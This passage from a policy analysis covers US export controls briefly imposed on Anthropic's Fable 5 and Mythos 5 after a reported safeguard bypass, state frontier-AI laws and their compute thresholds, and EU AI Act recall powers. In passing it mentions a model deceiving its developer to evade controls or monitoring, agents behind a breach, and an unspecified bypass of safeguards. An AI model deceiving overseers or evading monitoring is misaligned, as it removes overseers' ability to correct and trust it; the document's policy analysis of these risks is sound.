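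Rozenshtein, a law professor, discusses another defence. The regulations define technology to include information needed to make or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone use a cyberattack tool might count as an export. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Whether the filters could do so was the main factual dispute.

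He considered the legal framework plausible at first sight, but he was writing before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written after the letter's publication, called the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The department's case was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, although officials were mainly worried about customers. Barring the employees might have backfired, since some of them could be needed to fix the safeguards.

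### Notice, reasons and appeal

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Members of Congress, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had been required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026).

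In his letter, Lutnick gave a legal reason, the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but not the facts behind that conclusion. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence about the reported method of bypassing its safeguards, and had to work out which report had prompted the order.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Lutnick set no date for ending the requirement and did not explain what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted. In practice, the licensing requirement was a ban that the department could end whenever it chose.

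Appeal was also difficult. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or made without the required steps. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from that act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules let an affected company ask the under secretary to reconsider some kinds of decisions. Even if Anthropic could have used this process, it would have been asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior.

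A court can still hear a claim that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on both grounds. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to seek an injunction. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

### The voluntary system signed ten days earlier

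President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing for it in late May but cancelled the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, attributes the cancellation to objections from Silicon Valley. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, passed them on by phone in the hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. Trump then said the draft would get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and contained no penalties or licensing.

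The June version cut this to 30 days, although some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave agencies 60 days to design the system. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government early access and work with it to choose which other organisations would get the model first.

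The order gave nobody the power to block a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new AI models. Ten days after the order, a cabinet secretary imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

This was less of a legal contradiction than it seems. Section 3(c) only says that the executive order does not itself create a power to license models, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for breaking section 3(c). But companies had good reason to read section 3(c) as a promise that the government would not license AI models.

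The voluntary system did not yet exist when Fable came out, but officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the system's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had already done much of what the system was going to ask, working with the government in the weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. Early testing does not remove the need for the power to recall models, because some weaknesses appear only after release. But a company that cooperates and still loses its product after three days has less reason to cooperate next time.

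### The dispute over the safeguards

The government argued that a trusted partner had got past the barrier between Fable and the full hacking ability of the underlying model. According to Sacks's account, reported by Tom's Hardware, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

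Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It had said at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could release anything.

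The two accounts of the phone calls conflict less than they seem to. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times, that fixing such a weakness would take weeks and that others might still appear. A demand to fix it or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was therefore effectively a demand to withdraw the model. Amodei could refuse that demand and still be willing to work on a fix.

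Anthropic later published tests that support its view of the bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but Anthropic named the models, so others could repeat them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

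The government's strongest argument is that a small gap in Fable's safeguards mattered more than a gap in a weaker model's, because Anthropic itself had called the underlying model too dangerous for general release. This argument holds regardless of what the bypass revealed. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had passed the bar that Mythos set. This is a reasonable ground for treating Fable differently, but it would have applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

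Kessler told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked who had carried out that evaluation, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department has not published an evaluation that would explain the difference.

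### Critics on both sides

Marc Andreessen, an influential technology investor, and Sacks both defended the order, although they had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier. Sacks had helped to stop even a voluntary testing scheme in May. Japan Today reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely criticised the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI.

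Ball's own objection was about trade. The administration had a programme to promote American AI exports, and he told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that removing the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use made the programme irrelevant. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Some critics also warned that the order would help China. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order could not restrict, also produced the demonstration at the centre of the dispute.

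Supporters of regulation mostly objected to how the government had acted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI rules, argued that officials should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism. Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models under a proper statute. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it kept allied governments from using the model for defence when they most needed it.

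Suspicions of favouritism had some basis. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order on X and linked it to his department's earlier dispute with Anthropic. The administration said the two were unrelated, and officials gave a security reason for the order. Outsiders cannot tell how much the dispute mattered, because the government never published the standard it applied.

### How access returned

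Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days. The talks led to a partial return on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence rule for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable stayed offline even though it had more safeguards than Mythos, presumably because the government knew who would be using Mythos and could not know who would be using Fable.

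On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) but did not explain what had changed since 12 June.

The most visible change was a new filter that Anthropic trained to block the reported technique. It did so in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which made the restored product slightly less useful to paying customers.

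Lutnick's letter also recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic announced more detailed promises of its own:

- It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards.
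- It would quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on the first measure. The scale would have given officials a shared basis for arguing about the finding, but it would not bind the government.

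Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter did not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove noted that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models at will. The company had strong reasons to avoid another confrontation, even if it thought the first order was unlawful.

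The order also affected companies that were not subject to it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the request alongside the end of the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not.

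### A fast power with few rules

The order shows that the US government could stop a leading public model without an AI safety statute. The shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter. Few regulators could act as fast under a law that required them to gather evidence and hear the company first.

The government's information was much less reliable than its enforcement. Officials learned of the bypass because Jassy, the chief executive of Anthropic's investor Amazon, brought it up on a call about something else two days after the launch. Amazon also sells AI services that compete with Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that Jassy wanted a shutdown, but a competitor with worse motives could make the same call, and the procedure did not require anyone to hear the other side.

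Selective enforcement may also lead companies to reveal less about the next dangerous model, if they conclude that warning the public makes them a target. Anthropic had been unusually open about the dangers of Mythos, and officials cited the model's exceptional ability to explain why they had acted against it alone. A published threshold that applied to every developer would reduce the risk of companies withholding such warnings.

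Export controls also poorly suit some of the most serious dangers. They regulate who receives a technology, but the harm in OpenAI's July breach came from agents running inside the company's own research systems. A similar letter to OpenAI might have removed foreign staff from the project while the test continued. Export controls work best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers and has customers whose nationality the developer cannot check.

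### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The government had already used national security powers against Anthropic that year. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February and 3 March the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. It also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had never before designated an American business a supply-chain risk.

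The blacklisting was a boycott by a very large customer and its suppliers. It did not stop Anthropic from training its models or selling them to everyone else, and the Pentagon and other agencies were reportedly still using its most advanced models in June.

Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation while Anthropic's case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges, who weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation made under a different law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism,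 as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported, and called the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check".

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

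The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This could matter for pauses, because if the military insists on models that their developers cannot interfere with, those developers will be unable to stop or recall the models after selling them. The dispute began when Anthropic tried to limit how its models were used, so it also gives other developers a reason to hesitate before imposing their own limits.

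### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the government made a request instead of issuing an order. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

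The request concerned a line of research that the June order had not affected. A pause might give governments and companies time to replace weak encryption before attackers learned how to break it. It would also give a large say over who learned of the weaknesses to an agency whose work includes breaking codes. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued in an essay that month that nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few companies.

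The two companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. In June, officials had followed a refused request with an order within hours. Export controls might fit written findings about encryption better than access to a chatbot, because a written finding is information that one person gives to another. But the controls would only restrict who could receive the findings, so Americans at both companies could continue the research.

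## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The Commerce Department stretched export law to take Fable 5 offline because no federal statute gave anyone the power to stop an unsafe AI model. California's legislature in August 2024 and New York's in June 2025 passed bills to create that power in their states. The bills would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and let the state attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban, but neither ban took effect. Current laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents, but do not let any official halt a model because it is dangerous.

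### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) at a computing cost above $100 million. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

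The same ban applied to a company's own use of the model for anything except training or evaluating it. It would have covered Larkfield, the invented company whose engineers spent two months using a risky model to write code for its successor, from the first day of that use. Larkfield would also have had to give the attorney general a signed statement about the model's risks within 30 days.

Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. Its safety protocol would have had to describe in detail the conditions for a shutdown, which the developer could set itself. The requirement would not have covered copies of published weights on other people's computers. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have needed the ability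 to shut down a customer's training run.

The attorney general could have sued for damages and an injunction. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could also have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. A company that spent $300 million on computing could have owed up to $30 million for the first violation and up to $90 million for the next. The injunction mattered more, because a judge could have ordered the company to stop using or releasing the model.

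The bill did not require a state official to approve a model in advance. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that it had judged badly. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered whether its precautions were worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. The developer could therefore have defended itself by pointing to careless rivals, though the bill did not make that comparison conclusive.

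California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so a small model in a high-risk setting would escape the rules while a large one doing harmless work would face strict ones. He also preferred federal regulation.

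Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. The objection about size can also be answered. The bill was about mass casualties and enormous losses, which the largest models were the most likely to cause in 2024. Ordinary consumer and discrimination law is better suited to harms such as a small model wrongly refusing someone a loan. A developer also knows its computing budget before training starts, but nobody knows how people will use a general-purpose model until after its release.

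A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the size threshold was probably not his decisive objection. SB 53 demands much less of the companies above the threshold. The law firm Steptoe noted in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that its requirements are narrower than those of earlier proposals, which had included a "kill switch" and outside audits.

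### How New York's ban disappeared

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

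Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

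The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The new article drops the ban and the injunction and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. "Deploy" now means making a model available to someone outside the company.

Hochul's complaint was partly reasonable, since a company cannot easily predict what a court would call an unreasonable risk. But courts routinely apply similarly open standards in negligence cases. Legislators could also have answered the complaint with a more specific ban, such as one on releasing a model that fails a named test, but they chose not to include a ban.

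### What the three laws require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. The table compares the three laws with the two abandoned bans.

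| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first version | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Injunction against the developer's violations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
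| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty (first, then later violations) | 10%, then 30% of training compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three current laws, the heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model above the threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they set danger thresholds, what protections they apply, how they secure unreleased weights, how they use outside assessors and how they manage the risks of internal use. With each new frontier model, they must also publish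 a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Under SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

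OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face probably does not fit this definition, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the level of risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have been easier to apply, because both made a model acting on its own initiative reportable if the episode gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Even if SB 53 did cover the breach, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 3 August, about two weeks after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part.

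Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company could pass the audit while running a dangerous model under a weak framework.

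Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as adding to a patchwork of state rules. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers operate their models in all three states. The second description seems more accurate for frontier models, because the laws' definitions are nearly identical and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline and passes the Illinois audit will have little more to do elsewhere.

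SB 53 and the Illinois law also protect employees who work on these risks. In California, such an employee can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If the company retaliates, it has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway, and a court can issue a temporary order protecting the employee. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with the evaluator METR. SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations, because it does not list outside evaluators among those an employee can report to.

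### Could anyone order a stop?

Under all three laws, the attorney general can sue a developer only for money. The closest thing to a power to stop a developer is a filing rule in New York and Illinois. From January 2027, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. As written, the rule applies to training and internal use as well as release, so it covers more than any other rule in the three laws.

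The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and three people whom officials can contact. Neither law gives officials an explicit power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that does not file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $185 million a day, or $1,000 roughly every half second. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the main duties is $1 million, about eight minutes of that revenue.

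Other state laws might allow more than fines. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and New York's attorney general has a similar power over repeated illegal conduct by a business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave existing remedies in place, so a court might order a company to obey its own safety framework. That order would amount to a halt if the framework promised to withhold a model until certain protections were ready, but not if the company had promised only to consider withholding it. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a developer would argue that legislators deliberately chose fines.

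### How a company's own promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes but specifies only the topics the framework must cover. The company chooses the thresholds, protections and consequences, so it has a reason to promise little.

Suppose Larkfield's lawyers have to choose between two sentences for its framework. One is "We will not release a model that can attack critical infrastructure until an outside tester has approved our safeguards." The other is "We will take the results of our tests into account when deciding on release." Both describe how Larkfield approaches the question, so both probably satisfy the law, but only the first could lead to a finding that the company broke its own safety rules. The fine would hardly matter to a large developer, but the finding would hurt its reputation and could help anyone suing it over an accident,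 so a careful lawyer would recommend the second sentence.

Larkfield could also use the first sentence and rewrite it the day before a launch. Under SB 53, it would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the explanation could come weeks after the model's release. The requirement to give reasons still has some value, because SB 53 also penalises materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

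Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has described the older policy as voluntary and said it reflects what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements. Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that Anthropic will produce "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real,'" and expects companies could game legally required risk reports in the same way.

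There is a decent case for keeping the legal framework and the voluntary policy in separate documents. The law defines catastrophic risk in its own way, and a company that faces no fine for its voluntary policy can be more ambitious in it. But the ambitious promises are then the hardest for the state to enforce. Illinois auditors, too, will presumably check the document that a company names as its legal framework. OpenAI made the same split with its Frontier Governance Framework.

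Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be entirely separate from SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk, which arguably describes the policy. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following the policy, the rule against misleading statements could also apply. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave did not include legal exposure, so present evidence does not show that the law caused the change.

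### Models below the threshold

Newsom's doubts about measuring size look better now than in 2024, though for a different reason. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

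Under the three laws, the total computing power includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Including this later training does not solve the problem with the threshold here, because Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

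The way the laws add up later training has odd effects. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses 2 × 10^25 more for each round of reinforcement learning. If each version builds on the last, the totals are:

- 7 × 10^25 for the first version, which is below the threshold
- 9 × 10^25 for the second, also below
- 1.1 × 10^26 for the third, which is above

The third version needs a public risk summary, even if it is only slightly better than the second. But if the developer starts each version from the original base and runs one larger round of 4 × 10^25, every version totals 9 × 10^25 and none is covered.

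Distillation may be an even larger gap. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and the definition does not mention the computing used to produce that data. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make, but the final version dropped that provision.

Anthropic as a company is probably still covered, because training one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's claim about "most" of its models is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold. But the duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents apply only to models above it, so Anthropic may have neither duty for most of its products. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties, however large its revenue. The state would also have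 trouble checking whether a model qualifies, since developers usually keep their computing totals secret.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the compute threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The incident involved an OpenAI model, and he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so his claim needs some caution. If he is right, California could not have required a report on the most serious known AI incident of the year, whether or not it met the law's narrow definition of an incident.

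Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, the figure the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. The change might help only briefly. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two, so a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset roughly 15 months of improvement. The most capable models may stay above the threshold for longer, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make their models more capable.

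Other single measures have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this number. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on the capability index that Kaplan used (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first.

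Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and embedded auditors. These would track danger much better than a compute threshold, but a developer can plan around a threshold before training, while it learns the test results only afterward. A combined rule might use a low compute threshold to decide who must run the tests, and the test results to decide what happens next.

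California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The legislature would then have to pass them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation each year, which suits a number that goes out of date quickly.

### Enforcement and the federal challenge

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. This is weak evidence of how well companies have complied, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised account of incidents is due from January 2027. New York's will follow a year later and Illinois's by January 2029.

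In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Alston & Bird noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards.

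The order does not cancel any state law. To override one, the government has to win in court or Congress has to pass a statute, and SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it. The order had not stopped any of the three laws by early December 2026. In November, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York had opened registration for large developers.

The free speech argument is probably the more serious threat to these laws, because most of what they require is disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California could answer that test results and security measures are facts, unlike opinions about what counts as hateful. If a court disagreed, the states would lose much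 of the information a regulator would need to justify stopping a model. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would have been less vulnerable because it regulated what companies did with their models, but its publication requirements would have faced the same challenge.

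## The European Commission's power over AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can halt an AI model because it is dangerous, which no official in California, New York or Illinois can do. The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, is the only major Western statute written to let a regulator restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had only asked companies for information.

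All providers of such models must keep documentation and summarise their training content. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also deal with dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

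The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The amendment left the Commission's powers over models unchanged.

### From a warning to a recall

An intervention can start with an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel may alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority for an alert, or 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it, but it can extend this deadline by asking the panel for more information. It can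 also act without an alert.

The Commission's next step is usually to request information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission sets a deadline in each request and must warn the company that it can be fined for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. RGPD's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot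 watch the tests. Companies give few of the outside evaluators they invite this much access.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The table shows what each step requires and how long it may take.

| Step | Who acts | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk across the EU | AI Office responds within two weeks |
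| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | Needed to check compliance | Set in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Request to reduce risk (Article 93) | Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond first |
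| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Same |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

### How much concern is enough

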